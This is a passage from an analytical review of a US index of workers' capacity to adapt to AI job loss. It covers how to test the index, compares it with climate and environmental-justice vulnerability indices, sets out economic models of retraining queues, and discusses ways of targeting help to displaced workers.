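In the payroll data, the gap is largest among people in their early twenties, but the main version of the US index lowers an occupation's score only for workers aged 55 and over. An exposed occupation that employs many 23-year-olds therefore gets a higher score for its age profile, even though employers are reducing hiring at that age.

The two findings don't strictly contradict each other. The index estimates how well people would cope after losing a job, but most of the young people behind the payroll figures were never hired, so they don't count as displaced. Older workers could be less likely to lose their jobs and still suffer more when they do, as the Swedish evidence suggests. The Swedish sample excludes anyone under 24 or with less than three years in the job, so it can't show how beginners would fare.

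Manning and Aguirre count only the older group in the main version because research on its difficulties is better established. That is reasonable for an index of displaced workers, but a government that used the scores to decide who needs help with AI in general would overlook the group with the clearest signs of trouble so far.

Adding young workers to the age component would solve only part of the problem. A 23-year-old who can't find a first office job needs an employer willing to train beginners, and an index of existing workers' resources doesn't measure whether such employers are available. Competition for the remaining openings may also be increasing. According to Indeed figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), people with at least ten years' experience sent 30% of applications for entry-level jobs in May 2026. The same paper reports that the European Central Bank and the OECD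 attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy and long-run skill mismatches.

The payroll figures also do not show that older workers are safe. They count employees, so they would not change if a firm replaced one experienced worker with another who had newer skills. Kogan and colleagues found losses of this kind by following individual workers, and a test of the index would have to do the same.

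### A fair test of the index

A researcher with linked earnings records could compare the index's scores with displaced workers' later earnings. Kogan and colleagues used US administrative data, so suitable records exist, though access is restricted.

The researcher would publish the exact version of the index, including its weights and cut-offs, before the layoffs happen. Published descriptions of the study already give three different totals of vulnerable workers, so a researcher who chose a version afterwards could pick the one that best fits the results. For past layoffs, the researcher would have to rebuild the scores from data collected before each layoff.

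A study testing these measures should name its outcomes. The main one could be earnings in the year after displacement as a share of earnings in the year before, counting people who find no work as zero because leaving them out would hide the worst losses. Disposable income and missed rent or loan payments would be a fairer test of the savings component. The study should report every result, including any that is the opposite of what the measure predicts.

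**Measure the size of the shock.** Everyone in a closure loses a job, but some have to search alongside many others with the same skills. Useful measures include the share of local jobs in the occupation that disappeared and the fall in vacancies for it across the country. These do the work that flood depth did in the Hurricane Sandy study. A simple version of the test would be

loss = a + b × capacity + c × shock + d × age + e × earlier pay + error

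If the index adds useful information, b should be negative, meaning that workers with higher scores lose less than others of the same age and pay who suffer a similar shock. Everyone in an occupation has the same score, so the effective sample size is closer to the 356 occupations than to the thousands of individuals. Treating workers in the same occupation as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is.

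To test whether the index adds anything to simple rules, the researcher would measure the average loss among the quarter of displaced workers with the lowest scores, then do the same for the oldest quarter, the lowest-paid quarter and a random quarter. In Sweden, the oldest quarter lost 33% and a random group 22%. If the US figures were similar and the workers selected by the index lost 28%, the index would do better than random selection but worse than selection by age.

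The test also needs a rule for which layoffs count as AI layoffs. Employers' own statements are a poor basis because, according to the review from Brookings, a chief executive looks better blaming AI than admitting to having hired too many people. It would be safer to include all closures and large layoffs, then check whether the index works equally well where independent data show heavy AI use. Young people who never got hired need a separate test that follows school and college leavers and records how long they take to find steady work.

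Researchers could start by testing the index on closures from the 2010s. If it failed there, when other employers were still hiring, there would be little reason to expect it to work in a broader shock. If it succeeded, researchers would still need data from newer layoffs to learn whether it works when AI reduces demand at many employers at once. They might not have to wait long for results, because in Sweden, losses in the first year already identified most of the people who would still be far behind later. After five years, the worst-hit tenth was losing about four times as much as the least-hit tenth.

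## Where does the comparison between climate hazards and AI job loss hold, and where does it break?

Even if the US index passed a test on past layoffs, that would not show whether a method developed for floods and droughts suits a shock that spreads as employers adopt a technology. About twenty years ago, a group of climate researchers studied a related question when they scored the same places for vulnerability to both climate change and an economic shock.

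### Indian farmers, the monsoon and free trade

*Double exposure* (Leichenko and O'Brien, 2000) argued that climate change and globalisation both create winners and losers, yet researchers rarely studied the two together. Leichenko and O'Brien then worked with Indian, Norwegian and Canadian institutes on a project about Indian farming. *Mapping vulnerability to multiple stressors* (O'Brien, Leichenko and colleagues, 2004) offered the project's method as a basis for targeting policy. *Coping with global change* (Bhadwal, Bhandari and colleagues, 2003) describes the project's maps and preliminary findings in detail.

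The team first gave every district a score for adaptive capacity, which averaged a biophysical part (soil and groundwater), a social part (such as literacy and the share of farm workers without land) and a technological part (irrigation and infrastructure). For the climate map, they combined this score with a measure of each district's dryness and dependence on the monsoon, and used a climate model to estimate how warming would change that measure. For the trade map, they combined the same score with the productivity of crops that face import competition and the distance to the nearest international port. Districts that rated high on both maps were "double exposed", including much of western Rajasthan, Madhya Pradesh and Maharashtra.

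Using one capacity score for both hazards assumes that whatever helps a farmer through a drought also helps when imports undercut her crop. The team's village studies give some support to this assumption. In Anantapur, groundnut farmers faced cheap imports and a multi-year drought at the same time. Without irrigation, they had no other crop that would both survive and sell, which made them more vulnerable to both hazards.

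But the researchers did not test the maps against later harm. They surveyed more than 400 households in five districts, four of which the maps had rated as vulnerable to at least one hazard, so the survey couldn't show whether farmers in safer districts did better. The fifth, Jagatsingpur, is on the east coast, where a cyclone caused great damage in 1999. The team had expected coastal districts to score as highly vulnerable, but their climate measure covered dryness but not storms or sea-level rise.

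*Trade Liberalization, Poverty, and Inequality* (Topalova 2007) and a later paper, *Factor Immobility and Regional Impacts of Trade Liberalization*, measured the harm from a trade shock, the tariff cuts that India began in 1991. In rural districts whose industries were more exposed to the cuts, poverty fell more slowly and consumption grew less. The effect was strongest among the poorest and least mobile people, and in states where rigid labour laws kept workers from changing industry.

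These results support the double exposure index's premise that harm from an economic shock depends on people's circumstances as well as their exposure, but they do not validate the index itself, which used different measures. They also point to a resource that the US index of workers does not measure, the ability to move elsewhere. Job density describes only the work available nearby.

### No probability for a layoff

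An engineer can use decades of river records to estimate that a house has a 1% chance of flooding in any year, or 26% over a 30-year mortgage. Nobody can make a comparable calculation of a payroll clerk's risk of losing their job to AI. The Indian project had the same imbalance, because Bhadwal and colleagues could use a climate model for one map but had to assume for the other that trade reforms reached every district equally.

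Without displacement probabilities, a capacity index can rank people by how much a job loss would hurt them but not by how much harm they should expect. Suppose that losing a job would cost a payroll clerk $60,000 in future earnings and a translator $30,000. If the clerk has a 5% chance of displacement and the translator has a 20% chance, the clerk's expected loss is $3,000 and the translator's is $6,000. The exposure score that Manning and Aguirre show beside capacity cannot replace these probabilities.

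Climate researchers are better off here, though by less than the flood example suggests. Future emissions depend on politics, so nobody can assign them firm probabilities, and researchers use scenarios instead. Knowing the hazard also doesn't tell them how people will respond. According to *A synthetic assessment of the global distribution of vulnerability to climate change*, the IPCC judged in its 2001 report that knowledge of adaptive capacity was "insufficient for reliable prediction of adaptations". Scenarios are available for AI too, and both economic models described below use them.

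### Exposed and well off

In the US data, AI exposure tends to rise with adaptive capacity (a correlation of 0.502), whereas climate hazards often fall hardest on the poor. The climate pattern has exceptions, though. Hurricane Sandy flooded expensive seafront homes, and Bhadwal and colleagues found that the Indian districts most sensitive to climate change were not necessarily the most vulnerable.

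The difference also makes a capacity score more useful for AI job loss than for climate hazards. Many workers exposed to AI have savings and marketable skills, so if help were allocated by exposure alone, much of it would go to software developers and managers. A capacity score would add little if the poorest workers were always the most exposed.

However, the correlation may understate the danger to people with few resources. Financial analysts who lose their jobs can apply for office jobs that clerks would otherwise have got, but clerks can seldom apply for analyst jobs. Job losses could therefore hurt workers lower in the job market whose own tasks AI barely affects. Similarly, families displaced by a flood can drive up rents in neighbourhoods that stayed dry. Climate indices rarely measure this indirect harm, and neither does the US index of workers.

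### When the hazard destroys the capacity

A flood can ruin a clerk's house without making her typing less valuable, but AI may reduce demand for the same skills that the index counts as her means of recovery. This could make transferability and local job density less reliable as measures of her ability to recover. Savings and age should be affected less.

The transferability formula largely misses this. The clerk in the earlier example had two possible destinations, one with 1 million workers (similarity 0.9) and one with 2 million (0.6), and scored 0.70 without growth forecasts. If AI halves employment in the closer match, her score falls only to 0.66:

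(0.5 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 + 2) = 0.66

If AI halves employment in both, the cuts cancel out and the score stays at 0.70, even though she would have half as many jobs to apply for.

Climate hazards can also erode adaptive capacity. The Indian index counted groundwater towards adaptive capacity, and a long drought depletes groundwater. In Raipur, farmers used to grow a pulse called teevra on the moisture left in the soil after the main harvest. Higher temperatures ended that, leaving many dependent on a single rice crop. A sensible response to one pressure can also make people more vulnerable to another. Farmers in Jhalawar switched from millet and sorghum to soybean because it paid better, but soybean is sensitive to climate change. Similarly, a displaced clerk who retrains as a bookkeeper could find that AI can now do that work too.

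An index of skills goes out of date faster and more seriously than an index of climate capacity. The climate index can use literacy and roads for a decade without going badly wrong, but the skills index needs updating whenever AI becomes good at something many jobs have in common.

### How quickly exposure scores age

Exposure scores go out of date faster than capacity scores. Eloundou and colleagues assessed what a language model of early 2023 could do, and Lund and colleagues argue that this date limit compounds with two others, the use of an American list of occupations and the division of jobs into separate tasks. Dividing jobs this way is a more serious limit now that AI agents can carry out a chain of tasks from start to finish. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) argues that existing task-level scores cannot capture this change, however carefully they were built.

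Suppose a chatbot could halve the time a clerk spends reading invoices and writing emails, but she still had to move figures between programs and chase missing approvals. Her employer would have a faster clerk. An agent that did all four tasks would leave much less for her to do, even though her job involves the same tasks.

Some researchers now attach a date or version number to their scores. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) averages eight models' ratings of each task in job vacancies and ties its results to AI systems of late 2025 and early 2026. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) releases its table of scores in numbered versions so later studies can state which one they used.

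The 2023 scores correlate strongly overall with the newer measure in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, which supports researchers who still use them. This held for each of the three recent models that rated the tasks, although one gave noticeably higher ratings than the others. But the correlation comes mostly from the difference between desk jobs and manual jobs, while the US index depends on comparing different kinds of office workers.

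Climate maps go out of date as well. The Indian team used the 1991 census and was updating to the 2001 census. Manning and Aguirre's measure is easier to update because it keeps exposure and capacity separate. They could use a newer exposure score without rebuilding the rest, though the number of workers they count as vulnerable would change.

### A hazard that people choose

AI job loss follows from employers' decisions to automate, whereas no one chooses which town a hurricane strikes. The employer is usually identifiable, and so are the people who lose their jobs. People do cause climate change, but the emissions come from billions of sources and the damage may fall on another continent decades later. Governments can also alter the pace of automation through taxes, regulation or their own purchasing.

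Automation also brings gains, sometimes to the same workers. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* that AI's overall effect on employment was modest because firms that adopted it had extra demand for labour.

Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Labor, Despite AI*, linked US business surveys to tax records and compared workers within 900 firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022. On average, wages grew 2% to 3% faster for workers in the most exposed tenth of occupations than for their colleagues. But at firms that cut staff after adopting AI, the most exposed workers' wages fell behind by a further 5.5% to 7%. An index that counts AI exposure only as a source of harm would give many of these workers the wrong score.

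Trade is a closer parallel to AI job loss than flooding is, because the same decision can create both winners and losers. When India opened its markets, small farms in Chitradurga with family labour won contracts to grow gherkins for Europe, while silk producers lost business to Chinese imports. The double exposure map rated the whole district as vulnerable to trade. Warming can also benefit some people. In an estimate that Bhadwal and colleagues cite, farmers in West Bengal, Orissa and Andhra Pradesh gain slightly, although net farm revenue falls by 12.3% nationally. But those gains do not come from the same decision that causes the losses. When they do, as with trade or automation, a government can tax the winners to compensate the losers. Topalova drew a similar conclusion from the Indian reforms.

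### Droughts and rising seas

Disaster researchers often test their indices on hurricanes, which have a date, a path and damage records, but AI job loss looks more like a slow hazard.

| | Hurricane | Drought | Sea-level rise | AI job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast it arrives | Hours to days | Months to years | Decades | Probably years |
| Whether old conditions return | Usually, after rebuilding | Usually, when the rains do | No | Probably not, for automated work |
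| Who can change its pace | Nobody | Nobody, in the short run | Governments and emitters, slowly | Employers and governments |

In a slow hazard, much of the harm comes from what people give up while they wait. When Bhadwal and colleagues visited Jhalawar, the district had just had its fourth straight year of drought. A few farmers with larger holdings could live off stored crops. Small farmers sold cattle, tried other crops, took labouring jobs or migrated for a season, and landless labourers could only migrate. Bank credit, crop insurance and drought-resistant seed might have helped for longer, but complicated procedures and strict eligibility rules kept farmers from using them. Anyone who had defaulted on a bank loan could not apply for another, so farmers turned to moneylenders, even at three times the interest.

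Workers could get into similar trouble before any layoff. A clerk whose employer cuts her hours for two years may have spent her savings by the time she loses her job, so a programme that starts with the redundancy notice would reach her late. An index that scored her savings before the cuts would also overstate her capacity when she is laid off. Much of the early evidence on AI concerns employers hiring fewer young people, and no event marks the start of that decline.

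Neither drought nor sea-level rise matches AI job loss perfectly. Droughts end, and a farmer who keeps her land can plant again, whereas an automated job is unlikely to come back. Rising seas take land permanently, but over decades, which gives people time to move. AI could cause permanent losses within a few years, so a lot depends on how many people have to adjust at the same time.

### A queue for retraining

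*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models this problem by holding the total amount of automation fixed and changing only how quickly it arrives. In the model, employers eventually automate work equivalent to 35% of the workforce's jobs. A tenth of that is already automated at the start, so 31.5% of the workforce still has to find something else.

Adoption follows an S-shaped curve: slow, then fast, then slow again. It rises from 10% to 90% of its final level in 14.6 years in the slower version and 4.4 years in the faster one. At the peak, employers displace 2.6% of the workforce a year in the slower version and 8.75% in the faster one.

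Displaced workers then enter what amounts to a queue. Training needs instructors, places and counsellors, and an economy cannot add them overnight. The number of people who complete the adjustment each year is

M = Z × (1 − exp(−ρU/Z))

U is the number of people in the queue, Z is the most people the system can handle in a year, and ρ is the yearly rate at which each person would finish if there were no crowding. Levy Yeyati sets ρ at 1.26, using US records of displaced workers who completed government-funded training and then had a job. At that rate, a person takes about nine and a half months on average to finish.

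Each worker's own completion rate is M divided by U. Compared with the uncrowded rate, it is

(1 − exp(−x)) ÷ x, where x = ρU/Z

An example makes the crowding visible. Suppose a region can handle at most 126,000 completions a year.

| People in the queue | x | Completions a year | Each worker's rate, compared with normal | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 12,000 | 95% | 10 months |
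| 100,000 | 1 | 79,600 | 63% | 15 months |
| 300,000 | 3 | 119,700 | 32% | 30 months |

The waits are for a queue that stays the same length and that nobody leaves. Tripling the queue from 100,000 to 300,000 people raises completions by only 50%. A clerk with a year's savings would get through the first wait but not the other two. Her savings, age and skills are the same in every row, so an index that scores workers one by one would give her the same score in all three.

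In the model, people can also leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability insurance or retiring, when this is worth more to them than staying in the queue. Staying is less attractive when the wait is long or when many retrained workers enter the same jobs and push down wages there. Faster adoption raises the share of displaced workers who leave permanently from 8.0% to 26.0%, or from about 2.5% to about 8.2% of the whole workforce.

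The 8.0% comes from a 2024 survey of displaced US workers, and Levy Yeyati adjusted the model to reproduce it under slow adoption, so only the second figure is a prediction. In the survey, the rate was about 4% for people aged 20 to 34 and 18% for those aged 55 to 67. The model does not follow these age groups separately, so it can't show whether the extra people who give up would be mostly older.

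Speed also brings the economy productivity gains sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that the remaining gain would have to be at least 7.2% of productivity to justify the faster path if time outside work has some value to the people who leave, and 12.0% if only output counts. Estimates of the gain based on OECD work range from 4.1% to 9.4%. Doubling retraining capacity lowers the 7.2% threshold to 3.4%.

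The model also estimates the harm that displaced workers unintentionally do to each other. Under slow adoption, one more layoff at the peak costs the worker herself the equivalent of 1.22 years of average earnings. It also lengthens the queue, which costs everyone else another 1.29 years in total. Five years after the peak, the cost to others is 0.46 years. An employer that doesn't pay this cost may automate at the peak when society would be better off if it waited. Climate adaptation has similar bottlenecks, such as a town with too few builders after a storm, but people can't delay a storm to ease them.

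The weakest point is Z, the yearly capacity to return displaced workers to work, which Levy Yeyati acknowledges was not measured. The main case sets it equal to the peak number of displacements under slow adoption, 2.6% of the workforce a year, or roughly 3.9 million people in a workforce of 150 million. The main US training programme for displaced workers trained 37,119 of them in its 2024 programme year. That comparison exaggerates the shortage, since Z counts every route back to work and most people find jobs without a government course, but no one knows how many people the other routes could absorb. With half the capacity, the share leaving the labour force rises from 24.4% to 45.3% when adoption speeds up. The break-even gain also depends on how much work employers eventually automate, dropping from 7.2% to 3.8% if they automate 25% instead of 35%.

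### A model in which workers stay useful

Chequer, Papanikolaou and colleagues reach a much less alarming conclusion. In their model, AI must learn from data that workers generate on the job. A firm with enough data can automate part of a job and keep the worker, or automate all of it and dismiss her. Unemployed workers can pay to learn skills that AI lacks.

How much firms want to keep people depends on a number that describes how well human skills and AI combine. The researchers estimate it from the wage gains of exposed workers. In their formula,

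output = (human skills^0.484 + AI^0.484)^(1/0.484)

Suppose a worker and an AI could each produce 1 unit alone. Together they produce about 4.2 units, before the cost of running the AI. If the exponent were 1, they would be perfect substitutes and produce only 2 units together, so the firm would gain nothing extra by combining them.

The researchers then simulate large advances in AI over about twenty years and look at unemployment once the economy has settled.

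| Change | Long-run unemployment | Retraining rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 17% |
| Cost of adopting AI falls by 90% | 4.4% | 4% |
| Exposure rises ninefold | 6.3% | 69% |
| AI's data go out of date 90% more slowly | 6.2% | 34% |
| AI becomes a perfect substitute for other skills | 5.6% | 33% |
| Perfect substitute, and exposure rises ninefold | 14.8% | 62% |

As long as people and AI keep combining well, unemployment stays below 6.5%, even after changes the researchers call extreme. Making AI a perfect substitute for people does not cause mass unemployment by itself, but combining it with a ninefold rise in exposure brings unemployment to nearly 15%. Average wages rise by 93% in that scenario, so the people still in work do very well.

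The researchers find a case for insurance even in their baseline economy. A tax of about 0.7% on firms' profits and data sales could fund payments of roughly $120,000 to workers whose jobs firms had fully automated, assuming only one in ten of them could prove it. They estimate that the insurance would be worth as much to a new worker as 0.7% more consumption throughout life.

### Why the two models disagree

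Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the models measuring different things. Official statistics don't count people who retire early or move onto disability insurance as unemployed, so an economy could lose 8% of its workforce this way and still report an unemployment rate under 6.5%. Chequer and colleagues leave out this possibility, since workers in their model are either employed or looking for work.

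| Assumption | Levy Yeyati | Chequer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of displacement | Fixed in advance | Firms choose, and can automate part of a job |
| Retraining | Shared capacity, so each new entrant slows the others | Each person pays a private cost and never queues |
| Leaving the labour force | Possible | Not possible |
| Headline result | People who leave over the whole transition | Unemployment after the transition |
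| Evidence about AI | None; the amount and speed are scenarios | Firms that adopted AI in 2021–22 |

The treatment of retraining probably matters most. When exposure rises ninefold in the second model, the retraining rate goes from 17% to 69%. If that is a share of the unemployed, the share of the workforce in retraining rises more than fivefold, from 0.8% to 4.3%, with no shortage of places. Chequer and colleagues explain their low unemployment partly by this retraining. Adding Levy Yeyati's queue would keep people out of work for longer, though how much longer is unknown. It would also matter whether the change took ten years or twenty, whereas a comparison of the start and the end gives the same result either way.

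Levy Yeyati's results depend just as heavily on the assumption that automating a task removes a corresponding amount of work. If firms mostly automated parts of jobs and kept the workers, as in the other model, there might be little or no queue.

The evidence behind the calmer model is also old for this subject. It comes from firms that adopted AI before or around the release of ChatGPT, and Chequer and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture the effects of modern systems. Their argument that firms need workers' data relies on research showing that models get worse when trained repeatedly on their own output. But developers also improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from feedback on its results, and *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* bases its measure of exposure on that method. The more AI can learn this way, the weaker the case for assuming that firms will keep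 needing workers to teach it.

New data could settle part of the dispute. Chequer and colleagues are repeating their wage analysis for firms that adopted chatbots, using tax records for 2024. If exposed workers at those firms no longer see wage gains, the estimate that keeps unemployment low in their model will change. Levy Yeyati proposes measuring how completion rates fall as training systems fill up, and how quickly governments can add training places. Past mass layoffs could provide that evidence now.

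## Should policy be targeted with such an index before widespread automation arrives?

The tax records that could resolve part of the disagreement between the two models will take time to analyse, and governments may have to decide how to help displaced workers before then. Environmental agencies have faced a similar decision, and several used an index to allocate money before anyone had compared its scores with later harm.

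### California's pollution score

California has scored its neighbourhoods since 2013 with CalEnviroScreen, which multiplies a rating of local pollution by a rating of how vulnerable the residents are. The state designates the highest-scoring quarter of census tracts as "disadvantaged communities" and reserves at least 25% of its carbon permit revenue for them. According to the state environmental agency's press release *California releases CalEnviroScreen 5.0 to identify and prioritize pollution-burdened communities* (CalEPA, 2026), the tool has helped direct $9.2 billion to these communities and to low-income households.

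In *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool*, Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the index from public data and varied it in ways an expert could defend, such as using other health measures or another scaling method. Their preprint, *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool* (2023), gives the details. Of 8,035 tracts, 16.1% (about 1,290) could gain or lose the designation, which about 2,000 tracts hold at any one time. A tract's position could move by 44 percentile ranks near the cut-off, but by only 18 near the 95th percentile. The index was therefore fairly reliable for the worst-off places but unreliable for those whose funding depended on the cut-off.

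The designation roughly doubled a tract's funding. Huynh and colleagues estimate that it brought 2,007 tracts an additional $2.08 billion over four years, or about $1 million each.

Improving the index for one group can cost another group money. CalEnviroScreen's health category would arguably be better if it included cancer and kidney disease. But low birthweight, which is especially common among Black infants, would then count for less, and tracts with many Black residents would lose their designation. Replacing emergency visits for asthma with survey data on chronic lung disease would favour tracts with many immigrants, who use emergency rooms less. Huynh and colleagues also searched for versions that favoured a political party, and found that someone who controlled the method could shift designations towards it by up to 39%.

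The main proposed remedy for this instability is to designate any tract that qualifies under at least one of several reasonable models. California partly did this by honouring both the current and previous versions of the tool, which reduced the instability by 40.7%. Adding a third model would bring the reduction to 71% and designate about 10% more tracts. Critics reply that residents already struggle to understand one model, and that more tracts would share the same money.

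The problem came up again in July 2026, when the state released version 5.0. Six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin districts were in the top quarter in the draft but not in the final version (CalMatters, 2026). Officials said they had added newer data and corrected errors, and that most changes to Bay Area scores were very minor. Even a minor change can move a tract across the cut-off if it is already close. The agency has proposed softening the cut-off by keeping every tract that qualified in 2022 and adding those in the top 5% for pollution alone.

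Huynh and two colleagues want the agency to go further. In their letter to it, The Upstream Evidence Project's *2026 DAC Designation* (2026), they argue that composite scores are for exploring data and should not be the only basis for decisions. They recommend that money for clean water go to places with contaminated water, whatever their overall score. The equivalent for workers would be giving cash to people without savings and training to people with narrow skills, without averaging the two measures into one score. LAist reported that state scientists have defended their method, which they say favours wide use "without sacrificing accuracy". A rule based on single indicators would still need cut-offs, and some places would still fall just below them.

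The letter also claims that nobody can validate the CalEnviroScreen score, because it doesn't measure any real quantity. An index of workers' adaptive capacity is easier to validate, since researchers can compare it with what displaced workers later earn.

### Justice40 and its screening tool

In January 2021 President Biden ordered federal agencies to direct 40% of the benefits of certain climate, energy and infrastructure programmes to disadvantaged communities. The White House built the Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool to identify them. The tool had no overall score, so it needed no weights. A census tract generally qualified if it was at or above the 65th percentile for low income and crossed a threshold in one of eight categories, such as health, housing or water.

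Rudik, Lemoine and Marcheva (2024), in *Equity and Efficiency in the Bipartisan Infrastructure Law’s Adaptation Investments*, show that the tool's eight categories made little difference to which tracts qualified, so it mostly identified poor tracts. Among tracts that met the low-income threshold, 94% qualified, compared with 11% of the rest.

They then traced $10.1 billion of spending on climate adaptation under the 2021 infrastructure law. About 30% went to disadvantaged tracts, below the 40% target and slightly below those tracts' 32.7% share of the population. After the researchers accounted for other characteristics, tracts that were poorer or had suffered more disaster damage did not receive more.

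Part of the explanation is that identifying places on a map doesn't get money to them. Resources for the Future's *Implementation of Justice40* reviewed 445 programmes in 2023 and found no public mention of the initiative for 30% of them. Many federal grants go to states, which choose the projects. Others require long applications that poor communities lack the staff to write. Agencies also struggled to define a "benefit", so most counted dollars.

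Recent disaster losses were concentrated in the poorest tracts, but one prominent projection put the smallest future climate losses there. So whether money for disadvantaged places also reached the places most at risk depended on which measure of risk an official trusted. A labour ministry would face the same problem with AI exposure scores that disagree.

The initiative ended in 2025, when President Trump rescinded the order that created it. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Trump Rescinded Biden's Executive Order 14008 Establishing Justice40 Initiative* (2025) says this terminated the tool too. The website went offline within two days of the inauguration. According to Inside Climate News' *Canary in a Coal Mine*, data scientists had an unofficial copy running within 48 hours. Public Environmental Data Partners' *Reimagining A New Future For Environmental Justice Tools* (2026)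 describes workshops they held in 2026 on what should replace the tool. The copy preserves the data but doesn't oblige any agency to spend money.

van Deelen (2026), in *Lessons from “Justice40” Can Inform Future Environmental Justice Policy*, points out that the best policies of this kind invest in communities for longer than a presidential term. California's version rests on a 2012 statute and has outlasted several changes of method. Help for displaced workers would need to last at least as long, because their earnings can stay low for a decade or more.

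### The UN index that lenders may ignore

The United Nations has the opposite problem: its index has official approval but no funding tied to it. In August 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Multidimensional Vulnerability Index, which scores developing countries on their vulnerability to shocks and on the conditions that make shocks hard to withstand. Small island states had campaigned for it because lenders mainly use income per person to decide which countries get cheap loans. According to the United Nations' *Final text MVI Resolution* (2024), the expert panel behind the index found only a weak correlation between income and vulnerability.

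The resolution only invited lenders and donors to consider how to take vulnerability into account, and asked UN bodies to test the index (United Nations, *Draft Final Assessment Report*, 2025). In January 2026 the Secretary-General appointed 15 experts to advise on the index until 2030 (United Nations, 2026). That autumn Seychelles was still asking for the index to take effect, as James Alix Michel wrote in allAfrica's *The Price of a Narrow Metric* (2026).

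Supporters have also read too much into the scores. A speech published by the United Nations lists small islands, least developed countries and landlocked developing countries as the most vulnerable groups, because 70%, 63% and 50% of them, respectively, score above the median. But about half of the countries in any index score above its median, so the landlocked group's 50% is average.

### What Hinkel thought indicators were good for

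In 2011 the climate researcher Jochen Hinkel published *Indicators of vulnerability and adaptive capacity*, a review of what policymakers wanted from such numbers. He found six purposes:

- setting targets for cutting emissions
- identifying vulnerable people, communities or regions
- raising awareness
- allocating money for adaptation
- monitoring adaptation policies
- scientific research

Hinkel concluded that vulnerability indicators are suitable only for identifying vulnerable people and places, and only when the scale is local, a few variables are enough to describe the situation, and evidence from past harm links those variables to outcomes. For other purposes, he thought either that vulnerability was the wrong concept or that indicators were the wrong method.

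The US worker index meets some of these conditions. It has only four components, and research on displaced workers supports each of them to some degree. But it is national, and nobody has checked how the four work together against records of harm. By Hinkel's standard, if it passed such a test, it might be a reasonable way to identify vulnerable groups, but it would still be a poor formula for dividing a budget. Dividing a budget also involves judgements about fairness, such as whether a clerk who will lose $20,000 has a stronger claim than an analyst who will lose $60,000.

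### Five ways to direct help

| Help goes to | Can it start before a layoff? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Listed occupations | Yes | Misses struggling workers in other jobs |
| Listed places | Yes | Misses displaced workers elsewhere |
| People with high predicted losses | Yes, with good records | Needs detailed data, and chance limits its accuracy |
| Anyone laid off | No | Misses people who never got hired |
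| Everyone | Yes | Spreads a fixed budget thinly |

Manning and colleagues suggest using occupational capacity scores to simplify eligibility for some programmes. A clerk would need to prove only her job title, and she could get help before losing her job. However, losses vary widely among similar workers, as Athey and colleagues found in Sweden. Also, in most US states, the earnings records that employers file for unemployment insurance don't include occupation. Officials would have to rely on job titles from employers or claimants, who would both have a reason to choose a title that qualifies.

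Aid to a town can reach people a list of occupations would miss, such as café staff who lose their customers when an office closes. Athey and colleagues see a role for targeting by place and industry, because these explain much of the difference in losses between workplaces. But the share of highly exposed workers with low capacity to adapt differs too little between most US cities to justify favouring one over another. Places also have to spend the money well. Under the infrastructure law, competitive grants reached the poorest tracts better than state-distributed money did, even though poor communities find it harder to apply.

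The Swedish causal forest identified the people who lost most better than any simple rule did, but even a planner who knows each person's true risk of needing help can misdirect some of it. In *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026), between 50% and 100% of such a planner's help reaches people who need it, depending on how risks are spread across the population. At the lower end, everyone has the same 50% risk, so ranking people achieves nothing and the planner has to check them one by one, which the paper calls screening. For displaced workers, that could be an interview three months after a layoff.

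The United States has used predictions of this kind since the 1990s, when it required states to identify the unemployment claimants most likely to use up their benefits and refer them to job-search services. Black, Smith, Berger and Noel (2003) studied Kentucky's system, where officials assigned places at random when there were too few for everyone with the same score. Claimants who had to take part drew benefits for 2.2 fewer weeks and earned over $1,000 more in the following year. Most of the effect came from people leaving the benefit system when they learned of the requirement, before they received any service. The researchers found no clear sign that people with higher predicted risk gained more. Someone likely to struggle can still gain little from the help on offer, and an index of capacity doesn't measure who would gain.

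Helping one group can also make it harder for others to find work. Levy Yeyati cites research by Crépon and colleagues showing that assistance for some job seekers affects others who compete for the same jobs.

Unemployment insurance already supports people once they lose their jobs, without any forecast. A more generous US scheme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, paid for training and longer benefits when imports had contributed to a layoff. Workers applied as a group, and a government investigator decided whether trade had contributed.

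The evidence on that scheme is mixed. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica found that participants still earned less than similar displaced workers four years after losing their jobs. Benjamin Hyman later took advantage of the fact that approval was partly a matter of luck, because some investigators approved more applications than others. Workers whose group was approved earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, though the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. His method better accounts for possible differences between people who enrol in training and those who don't.

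Congress let the authority for Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in 2022, and the Labor Department stopped certifying new groups of workers. A version for AI would need investigators to decide whether software caused a layoff, which is harder than tracing imports. Two clerks laid off on the same day could get different help because one employer attributed the layoff to AI and the other to costs.

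The scheme also included wage insurance. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive half the difference in pay for two years, up to $10,000 in total. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026), a guest commentary, cites an estimate that this raised the probability of employment by 8% to 17% and largely paid for itself through extra tax revenue and lower benefit spending. Wage insurance needs no index, because the payment depends on the worker's actual loss. But it doesn't help people who find no work, and many of the worst-hit Swedish workers stopped working altogether.

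AI Frontiers also counts Germany's *Kurzarbeit* as wage insurance and credits it with keeping unemployment from rising in the 2008 crisis. The programme replaces part of the pay that employees lose when their hours are cut, so that firms can keep them through a slump. It suits a temporary fall in demand much better than a permanent loss of work to software.

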